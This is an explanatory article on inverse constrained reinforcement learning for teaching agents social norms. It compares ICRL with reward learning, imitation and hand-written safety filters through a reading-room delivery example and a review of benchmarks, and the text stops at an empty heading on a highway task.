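# Teaching agents social norms: inverse constrained reinforcement learning compared with reward learning, imitation and hand-written safety filters

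## What it means to give an agent a norm

A social norm is a rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow, such as queueing at a counter or keeping quiet in a library. Robots and software agents that work among people often encounter such rules, many of which are not written down. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), a family of methods for learning these rules, a program observes agents that already follow them and infers which actions those agents treat as forbidden. The three main alternatives are to learn a reward function under which the observed behaviour earns the highest reward, to copy the behaviour directly, or to have a person write the rules by hand and install a filter that checks each action against them.

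### What counts as a norm

According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, people comply with a norm when they prefer to conform on the condition that others will do the same and think one ought to. A habit can be shared by everyone without being a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not they expect others to do it.

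Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, make a similar idea more precise. They define a norm as an instruction to do, or not to do, action A in context C that enough people in the community both follow and demand that others follow. Lining up to order coffee is a norm by this definition, but putting milk in the coffee is not, even though many people do it, because nobody demands it of anyone else.

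A recording of behaviour shows people following a norm but mostly misses their demand that others follow it. That demand becomes visible when someone breaks the norm and others object, and researchers differ on how much weight to give those objections. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by sanctions that anyone can observe. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of the definition, since a community might follow a norm so well that nobody ever has to reprimand anyone. This matters for a machine learner because people voice disapproval less often where compliance is high, and those are the communities in which one would want to train an agent.

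### Why norms are hard to pick up

A norm can work without being codified, and children pick up much of what they need without deliberate teaching, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020). Li and colleagues describe a new employee in a care home who must learn where to walk without disturbing the residents, when someone may change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. Drivers also follow unwritten norms, such as slowing down in heavy traffic and leaving extra space behind a truck (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

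An agent can usually still perform a forbidden action, so it cannot discover a norm by testing which actions are possible. The norm that applies also changes with the setting. When Malle and colleagues asked people to name the prescriptions that hold in various everyday scenes, 95% of the norms mentioned applied to only one scene. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the right gap between two cars on a motorway slip road, which depends on speed, congestion and weather. Norms also depend on roles, so an agent that watched a classroom and expected one rule for everybody would conclude that the teacher keeps breaking it.

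Norms also vary in strength, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and they have exceptions. Sometimes two norms conflict so that every available action breaks at least one. More often, a norm conflicts with the agent's own task. For example, a self-driving car's task is to get its passengers somewhere quickly, but much of what other road users expect of it slows it down.

Prohibitions are also hard to learn from observation, because people who comply with one typically do nothing that an observer could record. Malle and colleagues suggest looking at what people give up. Everybody at an ice-cream stand would rather order on arrival, so waiting in line suggests a norm, whereas eating the ice cream suggests only that they like it. To use this clue, a learner has to know what people would have preferred to do. ICRL can infer this because it assumes that it already has the task reward.

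Li and colleagues recently placed language models in simulated communities, such as a café or a clothing shop, whose members followed a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule. Each model had 200 steps to infer the rule from other agents' behaviour and public sanctions, then had to complete its task in new episodes without a single violation. Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 55.3% of episodes on layouts it already knew. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so most of its difficulty was in discovering the rule rather than following it.

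The models' stated beliefs improved most after their own violations and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol watched 173 unpunished moves that contradicted its theory of the rule, and gave up the theory only after it was penalised itself. This is a difficulty for learning from demonstrations, which contain only compliant behaviour. However, the finding concerns language models reasoning over a transcript, and a dedicated constraint-inference algorithm might make better use of the same data.

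### The reading room as a decision problem

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels to an office on the far side of a reading room. It can cut through the room in 6 steps or take the corridor in 10. Each step takes 1 off its score and arrival adds 20, so the short route scores 14 and the long one 10. Everyone the robot's designers have watched takes the corridor.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its behaviour through trial and feedback, has a standard vocabulary for this:

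- The *state* is the agent's situation at a given moment. Here it is the robot's position, and it could also include the time of day or whether anyone is reading.
- An *action* is one of the choices open to the agent in a state, such as a step forward.
- A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It may assign probabilities instead of a single choice.
- The *reward* is the number the agent receives at each step for progress on its task: −1 for a step, plus 20 on arrival.
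- A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions from an agent assumed to follow the norm, for instance one colleague's walk round by the corridor.

A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the reward and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. With the numbers above, that policy takes the agent straight through the reading room.

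To represent the norm, one can add a *cost*: a non-negative number attached to a state or action that breaks a rule, kept separate from the reward. The result is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent maximises expected reward while keeping expected total cost within a budget:

> maximise over π:  E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ α

Here π is the policy, α is the budget, and R and C are the reward and cost of taking action aₜ in state sₜ at step t. E is the average over possible episodes when the agent follows π. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards and costs count for less. In the reading-room example, γ equals 1.

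A constraint is *hard* when its budget is zero. Costs cannot be negative, so an average of zero rules out even an occasional violation. A budget above zero makes the constraint *soft*. If each trip through the reading room has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1, the robot may cut through on one delivery in ten. Liu and colleagues point out that a soft constraint can even allow visits to states with very high costs, if those visits are rare enough.

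A soft constraint differs from a norm with exceptions because it allows violations without requiring a reason. A budget of 0.1 lets the robot through the reading room one time in ten, whereas an exception would let it through only for a reason, such as a fire.

Many algorithms handle the constraint by training the agent on R − λC, where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is the weight on cost. After each round of training, the algorithm compares the average cost with the budget. It raises λ if the cost is over budget and lowers it, never below zero, if the cost is under budget. If λ starts at 0, the robot cuts through the reading room and exceeds the budget, so the algorithm raises λ after each round until the corridor becomes the better choice. Under a hard constraint, λ never falls, because the budget is zero and no policy can have a cost below that.

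A fixed penalty has almost the same mathematical form. Li and colleagues give their newcomer the task reward minus a constant multiple of the sanctions it receives. The constant does not change in response to violations, so an agent with enough to gain from breaking the rule will break it despite the penalty.

The CMDP fits some norms better than others. "Keep out of the reading room" fits well because the robot's position determines whether it has broken the rule. "Pay before you leave the shop" depends on what happened earlier, so C can represent it only if the state records the payment. If two hard constraints together forbid every available action, the problem has no solution.

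### Four ways to get the norm into the agent

Given the task reward and a set of demonstrations, ICRL searches for a cost function that explains why the demonstrators passed up behaviour that would have scored better. Liu and colleagues describe the usual procedure as alternating between training a policy under the current guess at the constraints and revising that guess, until the policy reproduces the demonstrations. Designers can then use the learned cost function in a different task.

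Reward learning infers a reward function from demonstrations or from people's preferences between behaviours. When it uses demonstrations, it is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The learned reward combines task and norm in a single number, although a variant called reward correction keeps the known task reward and learns only a term to add to it. According to Baert and colleagues, the weakness of IRL is that it does not distinguish forbidden states from merely unprofitable ones when demonstrators visit neither.

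Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the policy learns to map each state to the action the demonstrator took there. Small errors can take the agent off the demonstrated path, where further errors accumulate. Liu and colleagues also note that the copied policy is hard to transfer to an environment with different dynamics.

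A safety filter checks each proposed action against rules written by people and blocks or replaces actions that break them. Scheutz and Little mention one version in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, a "normative supervisor" that continually checks whether a learning agent's actions follow all the norms. The agent under the filter can learn its task by any method.

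| Approach | Task reward | Demonstrations | Written rules | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRL | Yes | Yes | No | A cost function, usually with a policy that respects it |
| Reward learning | No (yes for reward correction) | Yes, or preferences | No | A reward function, or a correction to the known one |
| Imitation learning | No | Yes | No | A policy |
| Safety filter | No | No | Yes | A filter on the agent's actions |

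In the reading-room case, ICRL would infer that entering the room is forbidden, because a higher-scoring route runs through it and nobody takes that route. Reward learning would infer a reward function that scores going around the room higher than going through it. Imitation learning would produce a policy that turns into the corridor at the point where the two routes split. A hand-written safety filter would not learn from the observed behaviour, so somebody would have to notice the pattern and write the rule "do not enter the reading room".

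### Implicit and explicit norm learning

Scheutz and Little classify the methods differently, by whether the agent ends up with any representation of the norm. In *implicit* norm learning, the agent acquires only norm-compliant behaviour. Their main example is IRL, where the norm influences a reward function but isn't represented separately. In *explicit* norm learning, the agent acquires or uses statements of what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

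They think explicit norms have a large advantage when things go wrong. An agent with explicit norms can point to the one it followed and recognise when two conflict. An implicit learner has only its choice of action, which it cannot genuinely explain. Malle and colleagues make much the same criticism of IRL and reinforcement learning, but Scheutz is an author of both papers, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

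Under this distinction, imitation learning is implicit and a filter with written rules is explicit. ICRL is harder to place, and Scheutz and Little do not discuss it. Its learned cost function is separate from the task, and a designer can inspect which states it penalises, which a bare policy does not allow. But the function only assigns a number to each state and action, often using a neural network, and it contains no verbal explanation that the robot could give to someone who asked why it took a longer route.

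Scheutz and Little also built an explicit learner with very conservative rules. If demonstrators always take the same action in a state, the learner treats that action as obligatory. If they differ, it treats all the actions they took as permitted. It treats any action it has not seen as forbidden until it gets evidence or instruction to the contrary. In the reading-room case, it would immediately treat going round as obligatory. Scheutz and Little concede that an action nobody takes may be merely a poor choice and break no norm.

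ICRL partly addresses this because it is given the task reward, under which the shortcut would have scored 14 instead of 10. This works only if the robot's reward matches what the people in the corridor want. If they go round to reach the coffee machine, which the robot's reward leaves out, ICRL would wrongly infer that the shortcut is prohibited.

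## How constraints are inferred from behaviour

ICRL treats a detour as evidence of a rule, such as when an agent goes round the reading room for 10 points instead of through it for 14. ICRL methods differ in how they represent the rule and how they test whether it explains the behaviour.

### The basic loop

Most ICRL algorithms repeat the same few steps:

1. Train a policy on the task reward with no constraint. The robot learns to go through the reading room.
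2. Run the policy and compare the states and actions it reaches with those in the demonstrations.
3. Assign a cost to whatever the policy does and the demonstrators avoid, which here means being in the reading room.
4. Train the policy again on the same reward, this time keeping its expected cost within the budget.
5. Return to step 2, and stop once the policy behaves like the demonstrators.

One round is often not enough, because it reveals only the shortcut that the current policy takes. Suppose the reading room has two aisles, one giving a route of 6 steps and the other 7. The first round adds a constraint against the shorter aisle. The robot then switches to the longer one, which still scores 13, and takes the corridor only after a second round. Liu and colleagues illustrate the same process in a gridworld, where each round closes off another region until the learner's path matches the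 expert's.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, write the loop as a game. One player picks the policy π, while an opponent picks the cost function C and its weight λ:

> max over C and λ ≥ 0, min over π:  J(π_E, R − λC) − J(π, R − λC)

Here π_E is the demonstrators' policy, and J(π, f) is the average total of f over an episode under π. The policy player tries to score higher than the demonstrators after costs are subtracted, and the opponent looks for costs that lower the policy player's score more than the demonstrators'. With no costs, the robot scores 4 points more than its human colleagues. A cost of 1 for entering the reading room, with a weight of at least 4, removes that lead.

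### The likelihood of a detour

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which constraints would have made the demonstrations most likely. To answer this, they need a model of how people choose routes. They take the maximum-entropy model from earlier work on IRL, in which people favour high-scoring routes, sometimes take worse ones and have no other bias:

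> P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z

A trajectory ξ is a complete sequence of states and actions, and R(ξ) is its total reward. Z is the sum of exp(β R) over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how consistently people choose trajectories with high reward. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best one.

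With β = 1 and only two routes, a person who is free to use the reading room goes round with probability

> exp(10) / (exp(10) + exp(14)) ≈ 0.018

If people may cross the room, the probability that ten in a row take the corridor instead is 0.018¹⁰, or about 4 in 10¹⁸. If the room is off limits, the corridor is the only route, so that probability is 1.

The size of this gap depends heavily on β. With β = 0.1, which describes people who care little about a few extra steps, the probability of going round is 0.40 even without a rule. All ten walks would then go round by chance about once in 9,000 times. Ten such walks would still favour the rule, but a single one would be very weak evidence for it.

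For a set D of N demonstrations and a constraint set C, the general formula is

> P(D | C) = exp(R(ξ₁)) × … × exp(R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)^N

if every demonstration obeys C, and 0 if any of them breaks it. (Scobee and Sastry absorb β into the reward.) The demonstrations' own scores are fixed, so the choice of C matters only through Z(C), which sums over the trajectories that C still allows. Forbidding a trajectory removes its term from the sum and makes the remaining ones more likely. The best constraint therefore removes as much probability as possible without removing any demonstration. In other words, it forbids what one would have expected people to do and nobody did.

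### Finding a small set of rules

Scobee and Sastry point out that if any set of state-action pairs can be a constraint, the likelihood of the demonstrations is highest when every pair absent from them is forbidden. This constraint is useless because a robot that followed it could do only what it had already seen.

They avoid this by building the constraint set from small pieces, each of which rules out one state, one action or one feature of the environment. The search is greedy:

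1. Start with no constraints and compute how people would behave.
2. For each piece that no demonstration violates, compute the share of trajectories that would violate it at least once.
3. Add the piece with the largest share.
4. Recompute the expected behaviour and repeat, stopping when the next piece would barely improve the match with the demonstrations.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the predicted and observed distributions of trajectories are, and is zero when they agree. In the reading-room example, it equals −ln 0.018, or about 4.0, before the search adds the rule, and 0 afterwards. In their main experiments, Scobee and Sastry accept a new constraint if it reduces the divergence by more than 0.1, and the reduction here is well above that threshold.

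They chose KL divergence because the likelihood of a dataset shrinks as the dataset grows, which makes it hard to set a fixed threshold. But one walk by the corridor produces the same divergence as ten identical walks, so the threshold does not reflect how much evidence there is.

Adding pieces one at a time can miss the best combination. Finding that combination is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Scobee and Sastry prove that after i additions, their search has removed at least 1 − (1 − 1/i)^i of the probability that the best set of i pieces would remove. For large i, this is about 63%.

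In a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the inferred constraints matched the true ones except for a missing ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The agents were travelling from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, so they would almost never have made that move even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions could fit the data closely even though many of the inferred constraints were false.

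Scobee and Sastry also used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned a reward from people crossing the empty space, then searched for constraints that would explain the new paths. They found an obstacle in the middle of the floor, plus three spurious constraints elsewhere. The obstacle was physical, but the two-stage design might also help with social norms. Researchers could first learn the reward from behaviour in places or at times where the norm does not apply, for example by recording how people cross the reading room after closing time.

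### Replacing the list with a neural network

Checking candidate constraints one by one works on a small grid, but a robot arm or a car has a continuous range of positions and speeds. Scobee and Sastry's search also requires the environment's transition probabilities. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, remove both limitations by training a neural network to recognise permitted behaviour.

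The network ζ takes a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1, with values near 1 meaning "permitted". Its value for a whole trajectory is the product of its values for the steps, so one clearly forbidden step is enough to rule out the trajectory. Substituting ζ into the likelihood and differentiating gives the direction in which to adjust the network:

> average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the demonstrations − average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the learner's trajectories

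Here τ is a trajectory and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. The adjustment raises ζ where the demonstrators go and lowers it where the learner goes. The two terms cancel where both go equally often, such as on the walk up to the reading-room door.

Anwar and colleagues add a penalty for values of ζ below 1, which encourages the network to forbid as little as possible. Their full procedure has an outer and an inner loop:

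1. Train a policy on the task reward, with 1 − ζ as the cost. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the budget, and a bonus for randomness keeps the policy close to the maximum-entropy model.
2. Collect trajectories from this policy.
3. Update ζ several times using these trajectories and the demonstrations.
4. When ζ has changed so much that the trajectories are out of date, or after a fixed number of updates, return to step 1.

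Step 3 saves a lot of computation by avoiding retraining the policy after every small change to ζ. To correct for using old trajectories, the algorithm weights each step by the ratio of the new ζ to the old one. These weights become unreliable as the old and new policies diverge, so the algorithm monitors the KL divergence between them.

Anwar and colleagues aim to learn hard constraints, but they use a very small positive budget instead of zero. The network's output never quite reaches 1, so every action uses up a little of the budget, and no policy could satisfy a budget of exactly zero.

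In one paper's opening illustration, a lion is on the shorter of two bridges, but the simulator doesn't include the lion. The expert takes the longer bridge, and the learner concludes that it should avoid the shorter one without finding out about the lion. A robot can learn to avoid a reading room in the same way, without knowing that people there are trying to concentrate.

### Environments with an element of chance

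The formula P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) is exact only when actions have predictable results, because it treats the whole trajectory as the agent's choice, including the parts decided by chance.

To see how this goes wrong, suppose the reading room is off limits and the building also has a lift. Half the time the lift comes at once, and the trip takes 4 steps and scores 16. Otherwise the trip takes 30 steps and scores −10. The lift's average score is 3, so people who want a good score take the corridor, which scores 10. But if each trajectory is weighted by exp(score) times its chance of happening, the fast lift trips get almost all the weight. The model then predicts that 99.5% of people will take the lift, and when nobody does, the algorithm wrongly infers that the lift is forbidden.

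Baert and colleagues solve this by using *causal* entropy, which measures how random each action is given the current state. Their model assumes that an agent chooses an action by its expected value, before knowing the outcome. The lift then has a weight of exp(3) against exp(10) for the alternative, so the model predicts that fewer than 0.1% of people will take it, and no rule is needed to explain the absence of lift passengers.

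Their objective is to maximise the task reward plus a bonus for causal entropy, while matching the demonstrators' average *feature* totals to within a tolerance. A feature is a non-negative number that describes a state and action, such as 1 for each step in the reading room and 0 elsewhere. Each feature φᵢ has its own Lagrange multiplier λᵢ, and the algorithm alternates between two updates:

- *Policy:* train the policy on R − Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ plus the entropy bonus, so that each feature costs the agent its current weight.
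- *Cost:* compare the learner's average total for each feature with the demonstrators'. Raise λᵢ if the learner's is higher and lower it if the learner's is lower, but never below zero.

In ordinary constrained learning, the multiplier weights a predefined cost. Here, the weighted sum of features is the learned cost function. If suitable features are unavailable, a second neural network can learn them, and the algorithm updates that network along with the multipliers.

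Baert and colleagues prove that the procedure converges when the states and actions are finite and the policy updates run faster than the cost updates. They report that the neural version, which is an approximation, did better than earlier methods on a range of tasks. McPherson and colleagues' earlier causal-entropy method was impractical for large problems because its running time grew with the cube of the number of states.

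### Rules that hold on average

Chance can also make hard constraints impossible to satisfy. On a slippery floor, a careful robot may still slide through the reading-room door, and no policy can reduce the probability to exactly zero. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, therefore learn soft constraints, such as a limit of 3 units on the average energy used per trip.

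Their method keeps a collection of every policy it has found and alternates between two steps:

- *Policy optimisation:* find the highest-scoring policy whose average cost is within the budget, and add it to the collection.
- *Constraint adjustment:* choose a new cost function that makes the cheapest policy in the collection as expensive as possible, while keeping the demonstrators' average cost within the budget.

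Suppose people cut through the reading room on one trip in ten and the budget is 0.1. The algorithm can raise the cost of entering the room to 1 but no higher, because a higher cost would put the demonstrators over budget. A robot that always cuts through then has an average cost of 1, ten times the budget, so the best policy is to cut through on one trip in ten, as people do. A soft constraint can therefore accommodate demonstrators who occasionally break the rule.

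The budget has to be fixed in advance, but this doesn't restrict which constraints can be learned, because doubling both the budget and every cost leaves the constraint unchanged. Gaurav and colleagues prove that the exact procedure ends with a policy that produces the same trajectories as the expert's, provided that only one policy achieves the expert's reward. Their practical version raises the average cost of the policies in the collection instead of the lowest cost among them, which is easier to compute. The guarantee no longer holds for this version, but it still converged in their experiments.

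### What the demonstrations leave open

All of these inferences need an accurate task reward. Suppose the coffee machine in the corridor is worth 8 points to everyone who passes it. The corridor then scores 18 and the reading room 14, so a person with no rule to follow would take the corridor with probability 0.98. Ten such walks have a probability of 0.83, so they are hardly evidence of a rule. An algorithm whose task reward omitted the coffee would still calculate that probability as 4 in 10¹⁸ and infer that the reading room was almost certainly forbidden, and more demonstrations would strengthen this false conclusion.

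Gaurav and colleagues assume a known reward because it is hard to tell whether someone is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward or doing both. Liu and colleagues likewise note that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations.

The demonstrators also have to follow the norm. If even one recording shows someone walking through the reading room, Scobee and Sastry's model assigns the dataset a probability of zero under the correct rule, so the search would reject that rule even if thousands of other people had gone round. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this and would have to separate out the compliant demonstrations first. This is a serious limitation for social norms, because people break them and sorting the recordings by hand requires someone who already knows the norm.

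Finally, a constraint can be inferred only if people would otherwise have a reason to enter the forbidden states. Suppose a third route, across a courtyard, takes 20 steps and scores 0, and nobody uses it. Once the reading room is off limits, the ten corridor walks have a probability of 0.9995 if the courtyard is open and 1 if it is closed. That difference is too small to show whether the courtyard is forbidden or just too slow. Scobee and Sastry's threshold would leave it open, and an algorithm that forbade everything unseen would close it, but the data would not justify either choice over the other.

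ICRL can identify a forbidden state that the task reward makes attractive, but it cannot determine whether an unattractive state is also forbidden. This qualifies Baert and colleagues' argument that ICRL can distinguish forbidden states from unprofitable ones. The limitation becomes a problem when the robot gets a new task, such as taking a parcel to the courtyard.

Kim and colleagues calculate that identifying a cost function exactly, up to its scale, requires as many different expert policies as there are state-action pairs. No policy may be a mixture of the others, and each expert must be giving up some reward because of the constraint. A floor with 100 positions and 4 actions would require 400 such experts. Kim and colleagues call exact recovery a "red herring" on realistic problems.

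These methods offer a guarantee about behaviour. If the true cost function is among those the algorithm considers, some policy produced by the loop scores at least as well as the demonstrators, and its true cost exceeds theirs by an amount that shrinks towards zero with more rounds. A robot can therefore respect the norm on its training task even if it has learned the wrong norm. This is enough for a robot that only does that task, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will respect the norm on a different one.

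### Relaxing the requirements

Kim and colleagues infer a constraint from several tasks that share it. For example, a kitchen robot should avoid breaking plates whether it is making toast or washing up. Their algorithm trains a separate policy for each task and looks for one cost function that accounts for all of them. If some people deliver post to the courtyard and walk straight across it, the algorithm learns that crossing the courtyard is permitted.

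With only one task, the common practice of rewarding the learner for randomness makes overcaution more likely. This bonus gives the learner some chance of reaching every state, so the algorithm can improve its objective by forbidding every state the demonstrators did not visit. Adding tasks reduces this problem, but only for states that some task gives people a reason to visit. The method also needs the reward for every task and a rule that applies equally to all of them, whereas many norms depend on a person's role.

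Lindner and colleagues' method does not need to know the reward. Kim and colleagues describe it as treating all unseen behaviour as unsafe and allowing the learner only mixtures of the demonstrated policies. This keeps the learner safe if every demonstrated policy is within the cost budget, because a mixture's average cost lies between the average costs of its policies. Kim and colleagues object that a learner which can only replay old behaviour may do very badly on a new task. They were proposing a rival method, but their objection follows directly from the design.

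Demonstrators may also want different things. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that demonstrators fall into a few types with different preferences, all subject to the same rules. The trajectories are not labelled by type, so the algorithm estimates the probability that each one belongs to each type. It uses these probabilities to update each type's reward weights, then searches greedily for shared constraints, and repeats these steps until the estimates converge.

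Shah and colleagues tested this on a 6-by-6 grid where water tiles were off limits. The data were a shuffled mixture of ten trajectories from an agent that preferred grass and ten from one that preferred rocks. The algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden but also marked several ordinary tiles that neither agent had visited. So an algorithm that can work out what people want can still wrongly mark places as forbidden when people had no reason to go there.

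The basic loop also has a practical drawback because the learner discovers forbidden states by entering them. This is harmless in a simulator but could be dangerous or offensive in a real building. Some methods learn from stored data instead, but they need recordings of behaviour that may have broken the rule.

In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use only compliant demonstrations. They first learn a model of how actions change the state near the demonstrated paths, then use it to generate slightly different trajectories that would have earned more reward. If the demonstrators passed up an improvement they could easily have made, the algorithm treats this as evidence that a constraint ruled it out.

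They combine this with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard set of equations that hold at the best solution of a constrained problem. Under these conditions, a constraint can counteract the reward only where the solution touches the constraint's boundary. So if a person walks along the edge of a carpet when stepping onto it would be quicker, their path shows where the boundary is.

Zhang and colleagues report that, in simulated control tasks, their method infers constraints more accurately and produces safer behaviour than existing methods that learn from stored data. But it relies heavily on demonstrations that would be hard to improve on. If people take a wide turn out of habit, the algorithm could wrongly infer that the space they left unused is forbidden.

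### States from which failure is unavoidable

Even with ideal data, an ICRL algorithm may learn a different rule from the one its demonstrators had in mind. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) distinguish two sets of states in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. The *failure set* contains the states that break the rule. The *backward reachable tube* also contains every state from which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding failure, whatever it does.

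Suppose people push heavy trolleys past the reading room, and a trolley at full speed needs two metres to stop. A trolley heading for the open door at full speed from one metre away is still outside the room, but it can't stop before entering and violating the rule. Compliant demonstrations will never include that situation or a trolley inside the room.

Qadri and colleagues use this to prove that the two sets are indistinguishable from the demonstrations. An expert who always avoids the failure set must also stay out of the tube, because entering the tube leads to failure. An expert who avoids the tube also avoids the failure set, which is part of it. The best policy is therefore the same whichever set the expert must avoid, and so are the demonstrations.

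They then show that, under ideal conditions, a single round of constraint inference recovers the tube exactly. The unconstrained learner has some chance of visiting every state. The expert, who also behaves somewhat randomly, visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. A perfect classifier then gives infinite cost to the states that only the learner visits, which are those in the tube.

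The proof assumes that the expert eventually visits every safe place. Qadri and colleagues say that this is difficult to guarantee in practice, and that demonstrations from several tasks help. Without such coverage, the classifier would also forbid safe places that nobody had visited, such as the courtyard.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result with a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle. An agile version could change its speed and direction more than twice as strongly as a sluggish one. They trained on about 200 start and goal combinations, and computed the true tubes separately with a numerical solver. The learned constraints resembled these tubes, and the sluggish car's tube was larger. According to Qadri and colleagues, the difference between the tube and the failure set was easy to miss because earlier studies commonly used agile systems, for which the two are almost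 the same.

This weakens one of the main arguments for ICRL, which is that a learned constraint can be reused elsewhere. What happens depends on how the new agent moves compared with the demonstrators:

- *From sluggish to agile.* The new agent is too cautious. A robot that can stop instantly would still refuse to approach the reading-room door at speed, because the trolleys never did.
- *From very agile to sluggish.* The constraint transfers well, because it is close to the true failure set. The new agent can work out for itself how early to brake, as long as it plans ahead. A filter that only checked the robot's current position would intervene too late.
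- *From moderately agile to sluggish.* The new agent is again too cautious, because it adds its own stopping distance to the one already built into the constraint.

Sometimes the new agent may have no policy that satisfies the old constraint. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from systems that move in different ways, learning a constraint from each and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. If trolleys, pedestrians and small robots all passed the reading room, this would remove most of the extra area forbidden because of stopping distances, leaving little more than the room itself. They propose this as future work and have not tested it.

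## The test tasks, the scores and what makes a comparison fair

For several years ICRL had no common test, so researchers built their own environments, most often a small grid with obstacles for the algorithm to locate. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a shared set of grids, simulated robots and highway scenes, and Baert and colleagues later used the robots and highway scenes. The designers made up the rule in all of these tasks, which matters when a paper presents its results as evidence about social norms.

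### Grids with forbidden cells

A gridworld is a map of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time towards a goal. Some squares are off limits, and the algorithm has to infer which ones from demonstrations that avoid them. Liu and colleagues use a 7 by 7 grid with four different layouts of forbidden squares. In Baert and colleagues' version, each step reduces the reward by 1, reaching the goal adds 1, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Their environment also has a set probability of ignoring the agent's choice and moving it to a random neighbouring square.

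The main advantage of a grid is that researchers can compare the inferred constraint with the true one square by square. When Liu and colleagues did this, they found that most of the algorithms learned a policy that closely matched the expert's but usually forbade more squares than the true rule did. On tasks too complex to draw, researchers mostly judge a constraint by how the policy trained under it behaves, which can hide this kind of error.

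A forbidden square in a grid is not a social norm, because nobody in the grid expects anyone else to avoid it, but designers can add rules about how agents treat others. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes the "public civility game", in which two agents share a grid and head for separate goals. An agent ought to put litter in a bin and not push it onto the other agent. *MoralityGym* (2026) has 98 grid scenarios, mostly variations on the trolley problem. In one, the agent can pull a lever to divert a trolley from five people towards one. Trolley dilemmas also concern the treatment of others, but they have more to do with moral theory than with the conventions of any particular group.

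### Five robots and an invisible wall

For the robot tasks, Liu and colleagues use MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robot control, and limit each robot's position along the x-axis. Their highway task limits either speed or distance.

| Task | Aim | Rule | Time steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah (two legs) | Cover distance | x ≥ −3 | 1,000 |
| Ant (four legs) | Get far from the start and stay balanced | x ≥ −3 | Up to 500 |
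| Walker (two legs) | Cover distance | x ≥ −3 | Up to 500 |
| Swimmer (three segments) | Cover distance | x ≤ 0.5 | Up to 500 |
| Pendulum (a pole on a cart) | Keep the pole up, with more reward on the left | x ≥ −0.015 | Up to 100 |
| Highway, speed | Reach the destination | At most 40 m/s | Under 1,000 |
| Highway, distance | Reach the destination | At least 20 m from other cars | Under 1,000 |

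The half-cheetah, ant and walker move more easily backwards than forwards, while the swimmer moves more easily forwards. In each case, a wall blocks the easier direction. The pendulum earns 1 per step at x = −0.01 or further left, but only 0.1 on the right. It must not go further left than −0.015, so it can earn the full reward without breaking the rule only in a strip 0.005 wide.

Liu and colleagues chose the limits by experiment so that an agent that did not know the rule would break it for reward, and an agent that knew the rule would give up some reward to obey it. This is sensible, since ICRL cannot infer a rule that nobody has a reason to break. But it also means the benchmark would never include a norm against something an agent has no incentive to do.

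The demonstrations come from trained agents because nobody knows exactly which constraints people follow, so a constraint inferred from human recordings could not be checked against a correct answer. Liu and colleagues gave an expert agent the true rule, with a cost of 1 for every step that broke it. They trained the agent with PPO-Lagrange, which combines proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard way of training policies, with a Lagrange multiplier. They then ran the expert and, for the standard dataset, kept only the episodes without violations, whereas recordings of people following a social norm would rarely be free of them.

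None of the five position limits is a social norm, and Liu and colleagues say such limits represent obstacles. Baert and colleagues open their paper with social norms and drivers' unwritten rules, but test their method on a grid, these robots and the highway. They acknowledge that current benchmarks contain relatively simple constraints, often on location, and call for harder ones that depend on several objects at once. Physical limits are still in use. Zhang and colleagues tested their 2026 method on a simulated quadcopter and a swimmer that had to avoid collisions.

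### The highway task

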